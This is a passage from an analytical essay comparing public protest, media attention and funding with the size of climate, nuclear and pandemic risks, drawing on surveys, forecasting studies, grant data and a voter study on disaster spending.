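Most of these triggers are political or cultural events, but some are disasters. In January 2025, newspaper coverage in North America rose 74% in a month, which the observatory attributes largely to the wildfires around Los Angeles and Donald Trump's return to the presidency. But that November, five leading US newspapers ran 362 articles on climate change, fewer than in any other month that year except May, even though a UN summit was under way in Brazil. The journalist Chris Mooney, whom the review also quotes, suspects fatigue, and notes that the Trump administration sent no representatives for reporters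 to follow. By February 2026, coverage in the world's newspapers was 31% below its level a year earlier, according to the observatory's *Media and Climate Change Observatory Monthly Summary* (2026).

The fall was steeper on US television. The main broadcast networks aired 23 hours of climate coverage in 2022 and less than eight and a half in 2025, according to Media Matters' *How broadcast TV networks covered climate change in 2025*. Grist reports that experts aren't sure why coverage faded, and suggests that a major US climate law passed in 2022 may have made the subject feel less urgent. Journalists who spoke to Covering Climate Now, a group that promotes climate reporting, partly blamed the volume of other news.

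### What made the strikes possible, and what changed

The organizers of the 2019 strikes could draw on existing organizations and schools. According to the 350.org press release, 73 trade unions, 820 civil society organizations and 3,000 companies supported the September strikes. De Moor and colleagues collected 3,154 responses from marchers in the 19 cities and found that almost a third were 19 or younger. Young people mostly heard about the strikes from friends and schoolmates, and a single school can supply hundreds of marchers.

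Climate campaigners also had specific opponents. During the September strikes, 350.org and its partners unfurled a giant banner outside the UN summit in New York that read "ExxonKnew: Make Them Pay". The summit gave campaigners a deadline and an audience, as the UN's climate conference does each autumn. The IPCC gave them an official statement of the science, so they could demand that governments act on findings those governments had approved. Climate change also causes visible damage, such as floods, fires and failed harvests. Asteroids and advanced AI have no equivalent of the IPCC's long record, and there is little to film when a hazard has not yet killed anyone.

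Nearly all of these advantages remained in 2026. They may explain why a mass movement was possible, but they can't explain why it shrank.

The pandemic is the obvious first cause of the decline in turnout. Public health rules stopped people from gathering, and turnout in September 2020 was less than a tenth of what it had been a year earlier. But crowds did not fully return after the rules ended. RevDem's *Between Disruption and Renewal* (2025), a discussion of the climate movement's future, lists other causes, including new limits on protest, companies' lawsuits against activists and the rise of the far right.

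Britain is a clear example of the legal pressure. *Extinction Rebellion may have gone quiet, but climate protest will come roaring* (e-mc2.gr) describes how some of Extinction Rebellion's leaders started smaller groups, including Just Stop Oil, that became famous for disruptive protests. Parliament responded with laws that, among other things, made it a crime to carry equipment for locking oneself to infrastructure. In Germany, Last Generation activists glued themselves to roads until 2024, when hostility, fines and prison sentences wore them down. But new laws probably deterred people from blocking roads more than from joining ordinary marches, which also shrank.

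Many of the people who marched for the climate have also moved to other causes, such as the war in Gaza, according to Haunss, and some climate activists now organize on AI. The movement's message broadened as well. *Where Did All the Youth Climate Activists Go?* (Chen, 2025) describes a march before New York's Climate Week in September 2025 under the slogan "Make Billionaires Pay". It drew thousands of people, with fewer young people than before.

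### Competing worries and party politics

Haunss's account resembles the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, which holds that people have a limited capacity for worry, so worry about a new threat displaces worry about an old one. Earlier studies found that the 2008 recession weakened concern about climate change. COVID-19 was a stronger test because it was frightening, immediate and everywhere in the news.

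Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020 (*Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*, 2021). Average responses to three of the four questions about how serious climate change was did not change significantly, and the fourth, about the threat to "you and your family", fell by 0.1 on a five-point scale. Belief that climate change is real and caused by humans rose very slightly. After three months of lockdown, 55% of respondents thought climate change was the bigger threat to the world's future, while 33% chose COVID-19. When asked about the United Kingdom alone, they chose the two almost equally often.

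The same researchers also analyzed nearly 124 million British tweets. The share containing the word "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% between March and August 2020. People apparently talked less about climate change without becoming less worried about it.

The study's second survey reached only two-thirds of the original sample, and the period between the surveys included the September strikes and Australia's wildfires, which could have raised concern and hidden a fall caused by COVID-19. Evensen and colleagues doubt this, partly because only 3% of respondents said they or a relative had joined a youth strike. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people's mental health, calls the evidence for the hypothesis mixed and cites studies elsewhere in which worry about climate change fell during the pandemic or during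 armed conflicts.

The evidence fits a finite pool of attention or spare time better than a finite pool of worry. In 2026, 80% of Germans were worried about climate change, according to a Bertelsmann Foundation study cited by DW, while a demonstration in Berlin drew a few hundred people. People can stay worried indefinitely without giving up any time, but if they spend an afternoon marching about Gaza, they can't spend it marching about the climate. Simple crowding out still doesn't explain the data on news coverage, because climate coverage reached its record in 2021, during the pandemic.

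Party politics also affects who worries. Evensen and colleagues used a seven-point scale from very conservative to very liberal. Each step toward liberal raised the odds of calling climate change a bigger threat to the world than COVID-19 by 24%, so the odds were about 3.6 times as high for very liberal respondents as for very conservative ones. This probably understates the divide, because the calculation adjusted for whether respondents thought climate change was real and serious, and those beliefs tend to differ by party too.

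Political division can help or hurt a movement. A hostile government gives people something to march against, but Trump's second term has brought less climate news to American screens, and the climate law that Biden signed is mostly gone. In Germany, the far-right AfD campaigns against climate regulations. Linda Kastrup, a spokesperson for Fridays for Future, told DW that when the chancellor ignores the issue, people conclude that it doesn't matter and become harder to mobilize. The German figures also suggest that people disagree more about policy than about whether to worry. 80% of Germans are worried, but only a little over half want the government to spend more on climate protection.

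### Too much effort, or too little?

Someone who ranks hazards by the probability of extinction could reasonably conclude that climate change gets too much effort. Ord's estimate for climate change is a hundredth of his estimate for AI, and Halstead's is lower still. Climate change is also already well funded. Worldwide investment in clean energy reached $2.2 trillion in 2025, according to Menon and Dooley, so the foundations' $6 billion is a small addition. On this view, the next donation or activist would achieve more on a hazard with less funding and fewer activists.

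A donation might still have a large effect if it changed how governments and companies spend the trillions. A campaign that gets a coal plant closed or a subsidy redirected can have an effect far out of proportion to its budget. Estimating what more money would achieve therefore requires studying particular campaigns.

People who look at expected damage tend to reach the opposite conclusion. They can cite the World Health Organization's projection, which Fleming repeats, of 250,000 additional deaths a year from climate change between 2030 and 2050. Mountford told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that clean energy needs much more money because fossil-fuel companies are far better funded, even by the public. By this standard, the money also goes to the wrong places. More than 70% of the 2024 foundation grants directed to a single country or region went to the United States and Europe, though many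 of the most vulnerable people live in Africa, Asia and Latin America.

The projected 250,000 deaths a year are not enough to show that climate change gets too little funding. They are around 0.4% of the roughly 60 million deaths each year from all causes, while climate mitigation gets 2.1% of charitable giving. A case for more funding would also have to count harms that the projection leaves out. The projection covers only a few causes of death, such as malaria and heat stress, and stops at 2050, although carbon dioxide emitted now will keep warming the planet for centuries. It also excludes lost homes, harvests and species.

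Whether the decline in protest counts as a failure to track the hazard depends on how the hazard is measured. Deaths and damage rose while the marches shrank, but if Halstead is right that the worst emissions scenario has become unlikely, the extinction risk may have fallen along with protest. That parallel fall looks like a coincidence, because neither Haunss nor Kastrup mentioned lower risk estimates when explaining why protest declined, and the movement was still telling its supporters to fight for every fraction of a degree.

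## Nuclear war: movements that rose and fell while the weapons remained

Protest against nuclear weapons is a better test than climate protest of whether mobilization follows danger over time. It has grown and shrunk several times since 1945, always over the same basic hazard, while mass protest over the climate has peaked only once so far. Meyer (1993), in *Peace Protest and Policy*, calls the record "a difficult riddle" because American protest fluctuated enormously while the nuclear policy it opposed stayed fairly stable.

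### From fallout to a ban treaty

Some of the scientists who built the atomic bomb organized the first campaign, soon after the Second World War. Meyer recounts in *How to Save the World* that it lasted only a few years because fear of the Soviet Union overtook fear of nuclear war.

In the late 1950s a larger movement formed against nuclear testing. Above-ground tests were spreading radioactive fallout to people far from any test site. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which confined their tests to underground. The number of tests then went up. The movement shrank even though the treaty, which dealt with the fallout, did much less to reduce the chance of war.

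The Nuclear Freeze, the largest wave of American antinuclear activism, began with a speech in December 1979. Randall Forsberg, a young defense researcher, urged peace groups to unite behind the demand that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The groups had been asking the United States to stop alone. Forsberg predicted that most Americans would support a mutual halt, and Wittner reports in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* that five polls in 1983 found average support of 72%, with 20% opposed.

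On June 12, 1982, nearly a million people rallied in New York in what was then the country's largest political demonstration. That fall, a proposal to freeze nuclear weapons was on the ballot in ten states, covering about a third of the electorate, and it won in nine. These results are unusually good evidence because officials count votes far more carefully than anyone counts a crowd. Voting takes little effort, but organizers had to collect signatures and run local campaigns, and by mid-1982 the movement was active in three-quarters of congressional districts.

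In the same years, hundreds of thousands of Western Europeans marched against NATO's plan to station new American medium-range missiles in their countries. President Reagan responded in November 1981 with the "zero option", under which both sides would give up such missiles. That evening a State Department official, Richard Burt, told the activist Mary Kaldor that the idea had come from the protesters' banners, according to History News Network. The administration hoped to weaken the protests by adopting their demand. NATO still began installing the missiles in 1983, and the superpowers did not agree to scrap them until 1987.

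The most recent campaign produced the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, adopted at the United Nations in 2017. Its supporters deliberately stopped making arguments about national security. Reed explains that they presented nuclear weapons as a humanitarian problem instead, because no country could cope with the consequences of their use. The campaign worked mainly through diplomats and conferences and never had a rally like the one in New York. By December 2026, 101 countries had joined the treaty or were in the process of joining, according to Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026), but none of the nine nuclear-armed states had.

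### Protest beside the danger

No consistent series of expert risk estimates goes back to the 1950s, so any comparison has to use rougher signs of danger, and the table uses three. Most of the warhead counts come from Ploughshares' *Forty-five years of building a safer world* (2026) and the MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges*. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* sets the Doomsday Clock to show how close it thinks humanity is to catastrophe, which is represented by midnight. The table takes the clock's latest setting from *Composite model* (2026), a blogger's compilation of war forecasts.

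| Period | Warheads worldwide | Crises | Doomsday Clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-ban campaign, 1957–63 | Roughly 30,000 by the end, and rising | Berlin (1961), Cuba (1962) | 7 minutes in 1960, 12 in 1963 |
| Freeze and missile protests, 1980–84 | Over 56,000 in 1981, and rising | Soviet false alarm (1983) | 7 minutes in 1980, 4 in 1981, 3 in 1984 |
| Prohibition treaty, 2017 | Under 16,000 | North Korean missile tests | 2.5 minutes |
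| 2026 | A little over 12,000 | War in Ukraine | 85 seconds |

Protest matched these signs of danger best in the early 1980s, but only while both were rising. The Nuclear Freeze movement was already losing momentum in 1984, when the Doomsday Clock reached its most alarming setting since 1960, and the number of warheads kept rising until it peaked at about 70,000 in 1986. The number has since fallen by more than four-fifths, mostly without a mass movement.

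However, none of the three signs is a good measure of risk. Warhead counts are a better guide to how destructive a war could be than to how likely it is, and they can mislead even about destructiveness. Twelve thousand warheads are more than enough for a global catastrophe, and retiring obsolete ones may have no effect on what happens in a war.

Crises are a more direct sign of the risk of war, but the public learns about some of them only years later. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system wrongly reported that American missiles were on their way. The Soviet government kept the false alarm secret, so it can't have prompted the marches that autumn. The Cuban missile crisis, probably the closest the superpowers came to war, was public, but it happened toward the end of the test-ban campaign and did not start a new one.

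The Doomsday Clock did not move during the Cuban missile crisis. It already stood at seven minutes to midnight, and the *Bulletin* next moved it in 1963, back to twelve minutes, after the test ban. Its settings are a committee's judgment, and since 2007 they have also taken climate change into account, so recent settings aren't comparable with those of the Cold War. The committee also reacts to the success or failure of arms control, as protesters do. If protest and the clock move together, the committee and the protesters may only be reacting to the same news.

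### Why the Freeze grew

One explanation is that officials frightened people. Reagan and his advisers talked about fighting and winning a nuclear war, and one activist recalls in ZNetwork's *It was the summer* that the phrase "limited nuclear war" led her to read everything she could find on the weapons. Meyer and Imig (1993), in *Political Opportunity and the Rise and Decline of Interest Group Sectors*, link such talk to free riding, arguing that people are less tempted to free ride in a crisis, when staying at home is harder to justify, and less tempted still once a movement is large enough that joining seems likely to achieve something.

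But Reagan's rhetoric can't have started the movement. Forsberg gave her speech more than a year before he took office, and 59 of the 62 western Massachusetts towns that voted on a freeze the day he was elected, in November 1980, approved it. His rhetoric more plausibly explains why a regional campaign became a national one.

Meyer puts more weight on disagreement among elites. Experts and former officials usually argue about nuclear policy among themselves, and they appeal to the public when they expect to lose. By 1980 the SALT II arms control treaty had stalled in the Senate, and arms control advocates were about to lose their influence in government. *Nuclear-freeze movement in the United States, 1979-1984*, a dissertation, also cites higher military spending, a recession and quarrels with European allies as causes. It describes former policymakers, journalists, business leaders and clergy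 turning against the president's policy. Their support would help explain why respectable bodies such as the American Nurses Association and the U.S. Conference of Mayors endorsed the freeze.

This account explains the timing better than the first, but it is hard to prove wrong because it includes so many factors that a historian can nearly always find a few of them before any large protest. It is also compatible with mobilization tracking the hazard to some extent. If experts dissent because they think a policy has made war more likely, people who follow their lead are responding to a kind of expert estimate, even if nobody has put a number on it.

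The evidence that film and television drove mobilization is weaker. ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a drama about a nuclear attack on Kansas, in November 1983, seventeen months after the New York rally. *On the Beach* came out in 1959, two years after activists founded the Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE), and *Dr. Strangelove* came out after the test ban. Meyer treats all three films mainly as responses to movements, though they also got people talking. *Oppenheimer* drew huge audiences in 2023, when there was no movement to respond to. On the eve of that year's Hiroshima anniversary, a march to the nuclear weapons plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, appears to have drawn a couple of dozen people, judging by the organizers' photographs.

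### Why it faded

The Freeze got part of what it wanted. In April 1982 Reagan began saying that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and told protesters he was with them. By the autumn of 1983 he was telling his startled secretary of state that he might propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. In *Froze and reversed the nuclear arms race?*, Meyer (2012) describes him as running for re-election as a "born-again arms controller". Most activists didn't believe him, but they now had to campaign against a president who said he agreed with them.

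Meyer argues that antinuclear movements generally decline when governments appear able to manage the problem, whether or not they have solved it. He rejects the common view that people simply get tired of an issue. When the Freeze declined, military spending was still rising and the new missiles were going into Europe, so little about the weapons themselves could have reassured anyone. But the president's language and the prospect of talks had changed.

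Party politics absorbed much of the movement's remaining energy. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in 1983, the Senate rejected one, and in 1984 the Democrats put the freeze in their platform and lost the presidential election by a wide margin. Meyer (1993), in *Institutionalizing Dissent*, argues that American government is well suited to dissipating a movement this way because power is divided among so many bodies that some activists can always get a hearing somewhere, and the coalition breaks up as its members pursue different openings. News coverage also fell quickly after 1983. Wittner counts this among the causes of the decline, though editors may just as well have lost interest because the protests were shrinking. The freeze campaign merged with SANE in 1987.

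People disagree about whether the Freeze helped bring about the arms cuts that followed. Wittner thinks it did, citing the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, who said that his "new thinking" had absorbed the demands of antiwar organizations, and who met Freeze leaders and took some of their advice. George Bush credited Reagan's military build-up, which he said had exhausted the Soviet Union. When Wittner presented his case at the Wilson Center, a retired American arms negotiator and a former government historian accepted his general argument but disagreed on important points. If Wittner is even partly right, the movement helped shrink the hazard. Some of the decline in protest after 1987 would then have been a reasonable response to a smaller danger, though this can't explain the decline between 1983 and 1986.

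### What specialists expect

In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of causing a global catastrophe by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute then ran a study on nuclear war alone, with a lower death threshold. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 specialists and 41 superforecasters for the probability that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045. Most of the specialists had at least five years' experience in nuclear policy. Between March and August 2024, participants answered one survey on possible causes of war and another on policies, typically spending nine hours on the two.

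The median specialist gave 5% and the median superforecaster 1%. Members of the public gave 10%, but the institute had originally recruited them through Facebook advertisements aimed at people interested in world affairs, so they may not be typical. The median participant thought fighting between Russia and NATO would triple the risk. The median specialist thought a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would double it, and put the chance of an invasion by 2030 at 25%.

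Earlier surveys can't show whether the risk has risen, because each covered a different event. In 1997, 11 specialists gave a median estimate of 29% for any use of nuclear weapons in combat by 2047. In 2005, 79 specialists put the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years at 20%. No attack occurred, but that would be expected four times out of five if the estimate was right. The forecasters in *Russia-Ukraine Conflict* put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war beginning in 2022 at 0.35%, and thought this was about equal to the annual risk during the Cold War. If they were right, the risk in 2022 was similar to that in the Freeze years, when protest was far larger.

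Such estimates are unreliable. In March 2022, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon detonated over London in the following month. The highest estimate was four million times the lowest, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025). The gap between 5% and 1% in the institute's study is small by comparison, but those figures are medians, which do not show the extremes.

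The study also gives some idea of what more effort would achieve. Williams and colleagues asked participants to imagine that a nonprofit had $500 million to promote a secure crisis communications network linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states. The median specialist thought the money would raise the chance of governments adopting the network from 15% to 25%, and that the network would cut the risk of catastrophe by a quarter. Multiplying these medians gives a rough estimate of the benefit:

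10 percentage points × 25% × 5% = 0.125 percentage points off the probability of catastrophe

If a catastrophe killed exactly 10 million people, this would save 12,500 lives on average, at $40,000 each. The superforecasters' answers give about 1,200 lives, at more than $400,000 each. Both estimates probably understate the benefit, since a large nuclear war could kill many times more people. Even at the specialists' $40,000 per life, the network looks expensive next to a 25-cent course of antibiotics, so the case for funding it depends largely on those larger wars.

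### The money

Nobody seems close to spending $500 million. *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma, 2022) reports that private donors gave about $47 million a year for work on nuclear issues between 2014 and 2020. Foundations gave almost 130 times as much for climate mitigation in 2024, although Ord rates nuclear war and climate change as equally likely to cause an existential catastrophe.

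About $15 million of the yearly total came from the MacArthur Foundation, which decided in 2020 to leave the field and stopped making grants after 2023. Its goals were a stronger system of nuclear agreements by 2025 and a negotiated deal on weapons-usable material by 2030. An outside evaluation found that the groups it funded had done valuable work, but that the foundation's investments and the opportunities open to it "did not offer a line-of-sight" to those goals. MacArthur did not say it was leaving because the danger had fallen. It was in effect asking what its money could achieve. That is a sensible question for a donor, but it can lead to less funding as the hazard grows, because worsening relations between governments make the weapons more dangerous and a grant less likely to produce a treaty.

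People in the field called MacArthur's exit "a big blow", Inside Philanthropy reports in *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding*. Toma, who led an association of peace and security funders, expected the net loss to be only about $5 million a year, because Longview Philanthropy planned to give around $10 million. She was making the case for more money, and thought that merely replacing MacArthur's grants would leave the field badly neglected.

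In April 2025 the Carnegie Corporation, the field's largest private funder, announced a consortium with Longview and others, starting with up to $10.2 million (Carnegie Corporation of New York, *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announced*, 2025). Nearly 500 applicants responded to its first call for proposals. In January 2026 the consortium funded 12 of them, with $5.44 million in total (Carnegie Corporation of New York, *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards*, 2026). The 2.4% acceptance rate suggests that money is scarcer than people willing to do the work, though many of the rejected proposals may have been weak.

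On the same day, Carnegie announced 20 grants of its own, worth $8.2 million. Eight of them were its share of the consortium's round, so the two announcements total about $10.7 million. The money pays for war games, studies of verification, unofficial talks with Russia and training for young specialists. The grant closest to public campaigning in Carnegie Corporation of New York's *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Awarded* (2026) is $500,000 for ReThink Media to develop narratives and communications support for safer nuclear policies.

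Some of these funders started this work during the last great wave of protest. Ploughshares began in 1981, Carnegie's nuclear program in 1983 and MacArthur's work on international security in 1984. Philanthropic funding continued for decades after the marches stopped, but it mostly paid for experts.

### After New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026. In May, Kennedy wrote that both governments claimed to be open to a new deal but had taken no real steps toward one, and that China still declined to join talks (*Arms control, risk reduction, and the art of the possible*, 2026). In late September, the Kremlin said negotiations should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026).

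In November the American, Russian and Chinese leaders met in Shenzhen, agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks and repeated that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, according to *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Reagan was under pressure from a mass movement when he adopted that sentence in 1982. Its repetition in 2026 probably means less. The median participant in the institute's study thought that summits between adversaries made no difference to the risk of catastrophe.

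Activists were still protesting on a small scale. In September, members of the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, the main British antinuclear group, lay down under a 20-foot inflatable mushroom cloud in Liverpool (McCarrick, *Mushroom cloud rises over Liverpool*, 2026). In the United States, Defuse Nuclear War, a coalition of more than 200 organizations and organizers, reports over 150 in-person actions since June 2022, or about three a month.

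The crowds were small even though many people were concerned. Williams and colleagues cite polls showing that 34% of American adults thought a nuclear war was likely within ten years in February 2022, days after Russia invaded Ukraine, and 67% did two years later. Some of the rise may be due to method, since the figures come from different polling companies, but even the lower one is about a third of adults.

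On Meyer's account, 2026 should have been a promising year for a new movement. Arms control had broken down, as it had in 1980, and prominent figures were again appealing to the public. *AI for peace* (Diaz-Maurin 2026) reports that in July an assembly of Nobel laureates, scientists and religious leaders at the Vatican urged people to mobilize against the arms races in nuclear weapons and AI. No mass protest seems to have followed by December. Favorable conditions may still be necessary for a movement, but they were evidently not enough in this case. The Freeze also had thousands of local volunteers, churches and unions ready to act, and a demand simple enough to fit on a ballot. Toma described a few under-resourced grassroots groups in 2022, and the grants announced since have mostly gone to research institutes.

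## Pandemics: attention during outbreaks and neglect between them

COVID-19 caused about 22.1 million excess deaths between 2020 and 2023, according to the World Health Organization's yearly data report, *World Health Statistics 2026*. Excess deaths are deaths above the number that earlier trends would predict, so they include people who died because the pandemic disrupted other medical care. Governments reported only 7.0 million deaths from COVID-19. *Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories* estimates that the disease alone caused 18.0 million deaths.

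WHO projects that climate change will cause 250,000 deaths a year after 2030. At that rate, it would take 88 years to kill as many people as the pandemic did. But the pandemic killed only about 0.3% of humanity, and would have had to be about 36 times as deadly to count as a global catastrophe.

People organized over COVID-19, but mostly for purposes other than preventing the next pandemic. If mobilization followed deaths, a large movement for prevention should have appeared by about 2022.

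### What people marched for

The largest crowds opposed the restrictions. On one Saturday in August 2021, the French interior ministry counted 237,000 people across the country protesting against the health pass required for restaurants and long-distance trains. Police estimated that about 40,000 marched in Vienna that November, after Austria announced compulsory vaccination. Early in 2022, Canadian truckers and their supporters blocked central Ottawa for about three weeks.

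Groups of bereaved relatives were much smaller. Covid-19 Bereaved Families for Justice, the best known in Britain, has several thousand members. In 2021 its volunteers began painting a red heart for each of the country's Covid dead, then about 150,000, on a wall opposite Parliament. A photograph in China Daily's *WHO: True COVID-19 death toll estimated at 14.9m* (2023) shows families outside a Brooklyn nursing home in October 2020, demanding that New York's governor apologize for his handling of outbreaks in nursing homes. Most of these groups wanted an explanation or an apology for what had already happened, but such campaigns can also help with prevention. The British families campaigned for a public inquiry, and its first report, in 2024, was about the country's failure to prepare.

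Campaigns for preparedness had an even smaller public following. Guarding Against Pandemics, one of the most ambitious in the United States, lobbied Congress and lost its main funder, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, when his exchange collapsed in November 2022.

Crowd sizes exaggerate the contrast somewhat. People who feared the virus had good reason to avoid crowds, so marches tended to attract those who feared it least. But this can't explain why so few people marched for prevention after 2022, when most had gone back to concerts and football matches.

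Opponents of restrictions had practical advantages. They knew who had imposed the rules, the rules burdened them every day, and a government could grant their demand within a week. People who wanted to prevent the next pandemic had to ask for better ventilation, disease surveillance and spare vaccine factories, and nobody was obviously to blame for the lack of these. The people these measures would save also don't know who they are. By 2022 most people in rich countries had received a vaccine, which may have made the problem look solved. This would fit Meyer's account of antinuclear protest, in which movements decline once governments appear able to manage a danger.

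### AIDS, a disease with a movement

AIDS had killed about 20,000 Americans by March 1987, when activists in New York founded the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power (ACT UP). COVID-19 later killed over 50 times as many Americans, but no comparable activist group formed in response.

Many early members of ACT UP were gay men who already knew each other through political groups, bars, newspapers and the volunteer organizations that cared for the sick. AIDS patients also often lived for years after a diagnosis, long enough to study the disease and confront officials in person, whereas people who died of COVID-19 usually died within weeks.

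ACT UP protested at institutions that could meet its demands. In October 1988, more than a thousand people surrounded the headquarters of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves new drugs in the United States, and demanded earlier access to experimental treatments. About a week later, the FDA announced faster procedures for drugs for life-threatening diseases, though officials had been working on these for months, so the protest was not the only cause. In September 1989, activists got into the New York Stock Exchange to protest the price of AZT, then the only approved drug against HIV. Its maker, Burroughs Wellcome, cut the price by 20% four days later. Other members taught themselves virology and the design of drug trials, and eventually sat on the committees that planned the trials.

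The large growth in US global health spending in the 2000s came mainly from new programs against AIDS and malaria, according to *Breaking Down the U.S. Global Health Budget by Program Area*, by the health policy research organization KFF. Activists in South Africa and the United States had campaigned for cheap AIDS treatment in poor countries, though evangelical Christians and President George W. Bush's own interest probably mattered as much.

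AIDS therefore suggests that a disease can produce a strong movement when the sufferers have time, ties to each other and somebody to confront. It is weaker evidence that people will mobilize for prevention. ACT UP promoted condoms and clean needles, but its best-known victories concerned treatment for people who already had the virus, and it had no reason to campaign against diseases that didn't exist yet. The nearest equivalent for COVID-19 is probably the network of long COVID patients, who also live with an illness for years and pressed for research into it. Congress gave the National Institutes of Health $1.15 billion for that research in December 2020, again to help people who were already sick.

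### Budgets after each outbreak

Public health officials call the usual pattern a cycle of panic and neglect. Governments spend heavily during an outbreak, then lose interest until the next one.

SARS, a coronavirus, killed fewer than 800 people in 2003, and interest in it soon faded. The vaccine researcher Peter Hotez told Congress in March 2020, when another coronavirus was spreading, that his team had developed a candidate SARS vaccine but could not find the money to test it in people because interest had faded. Federal grants to prepare American hospitals for emergencies fell from $515 million in 2004 to about $275 million in 2020. The 2004 funding was more a response to the terrorist and anthrax attacks of 2001 than to SARS, but the later decline fits the pattern of neglect between outbreaks.

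The West African Ebola epidemic prompted Congress to approve $5.4 billion in emergency funds in December 2014. Less than two years later, while Congress argued over money to fight the Zika virus, the White House moved more than $500 million of unspent Ebola funds to that effort.

Outbreaks barely changed routine budgets. The core budget of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, stayed between roughly $6.5 billion and $8 billion from 2011 to 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Those figures are not adjusted for inflation, so a flat budget bought less each year. KFF similarly describes US global health funding as flat for a decade, apart from spikes of emergency money for Ebola, Zika and COVID-19.

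COVID-19 led Congress to raise the CDC's core funding in 2022 and 2023, and most of the increase has lasted despite slight cuts in 2024 and 2026. The Biden administration wanted much more. In September 2021 it proposed a $65 billion plan to prepare for future pandemics, but Congress never funded most of it.

"Neglect" may be too strong a word for a budget of several billion dollars. The figures show that outbreaks lead to large sums for the response, but only small or temporary changes in what governments spend between outbreaks.

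### Voters and the value of preparing

One explanation is that politicians gain nothing by preparing. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) tested this for floods, hurricanes, fires and similar disasters in the United States, using data on disaster damage, federal spending and votes in nearly all 3,141 counties over the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Relief spending included payments to farmers who had lost crops, and preparedness spending included flood barriers and earthquake planning. Between 1985 and 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

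They then estimated an equation of this form:

vote share of the president's party = a × damage + b × relief + c × preparedness + d × previous vote share + county effect + year effect

The county effect removes lasting differences between places, such as a county that always votes Republican or always floods, and the year effect removes national swings. The remaining variation shows whether the president's party did unusually well in a county that had received unusually large amounts of money. Damage and spending are measured as logarithms of dollars per person because a few counties had very large totals.

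An increase in relief spending from $1 to $10 per person raised the vote share of the president's party by about 0.77 percentage points, or roughly one additional vote for every $27,000 spent. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes, even when the government started and finished a project within one presidential term.

But preparedness worked. A 1% increase over two election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by 0.105%. That 1% cost $6.7 million and prevented about $49.4 million of damage, or $7.37 for each dollar. Flood barriers keep working after that, though they wear out, and later savings are worth less than immediate ones. Healy and Malhotra assumed 4% annual interest and 6% annual wear, which together shrink the benefit by a factor of about 1.47 with each four-year cycle:

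$7.37 × (1/1.47 + 1/1.47² + 1/1.47³ + …) ≈ $15

A dollar of preparedness was therefore worth about $15. This is an average over the projects the government chose to fund, and if it chose the best ones first, the next dollar would achieve less. On the other hand, the damage figures cover only property and crops, so the estimate leaves out any lives saved.

The study was less successful at explaining why voters behaved this way. Only relief that went directly to individuals won votes, while money for clearing debris, for example, did not. This suggests that people reward a check more readily than a public service. Nearly all preparedness spending went to public services, and the 0.4% that went to individuals was too little to show whether voters would reward preparedness spending paid as checks. The researchers also had no measure of news coverage, which could matter a great deal.

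The effect of relief may be smaller than it looks. Presidents sent more relief to counties that had supported them in the last election. The equation adjusts for that, but the White House might also have sent more to counties it could tell were already shifting in its favor, and the equation doesn't adjust for this. The study also provides little evidence about Congress, because its estimates for Senate elections were too imprecise to use.

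A very visible disaster can change priorities for a while. In 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, Californians approved $4.1 billion in borrowing for flood control, and 30% of New Orleans residents named repairing levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters named flood protection as their top concern. The 2008 question seems to have been stricter, which may explain some of the drop.

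The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* challenges the idea that the public is indifferent. It summarizes a 2022 study by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, which found that legislators underestimate voters' interest in preparedness. The two views could both be right, because people may support flood barriers when asked and still not think of them when they vote. Project Impact, a program that Healy and Malhotra describe, offers some hope of closing this common gap between concern and action. In the late 1990s, it gave 57 communities up to $1 million each to prepare for disasters with local businesses and leaders. The Democrats, who held the presidency, did 1.9% better in those counties in 2000 than elsewhere, relative to 1996, though other differences between the counties could explain that result.

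None of these data concern pandemics, and the $15 return can't be carried over to vaccine factories or disease surveillance. The political problem is probably worse for pandemics, though, because voters can see a new levee but have nothing to look at when a program stops outbreaks early.

### How likely another one is

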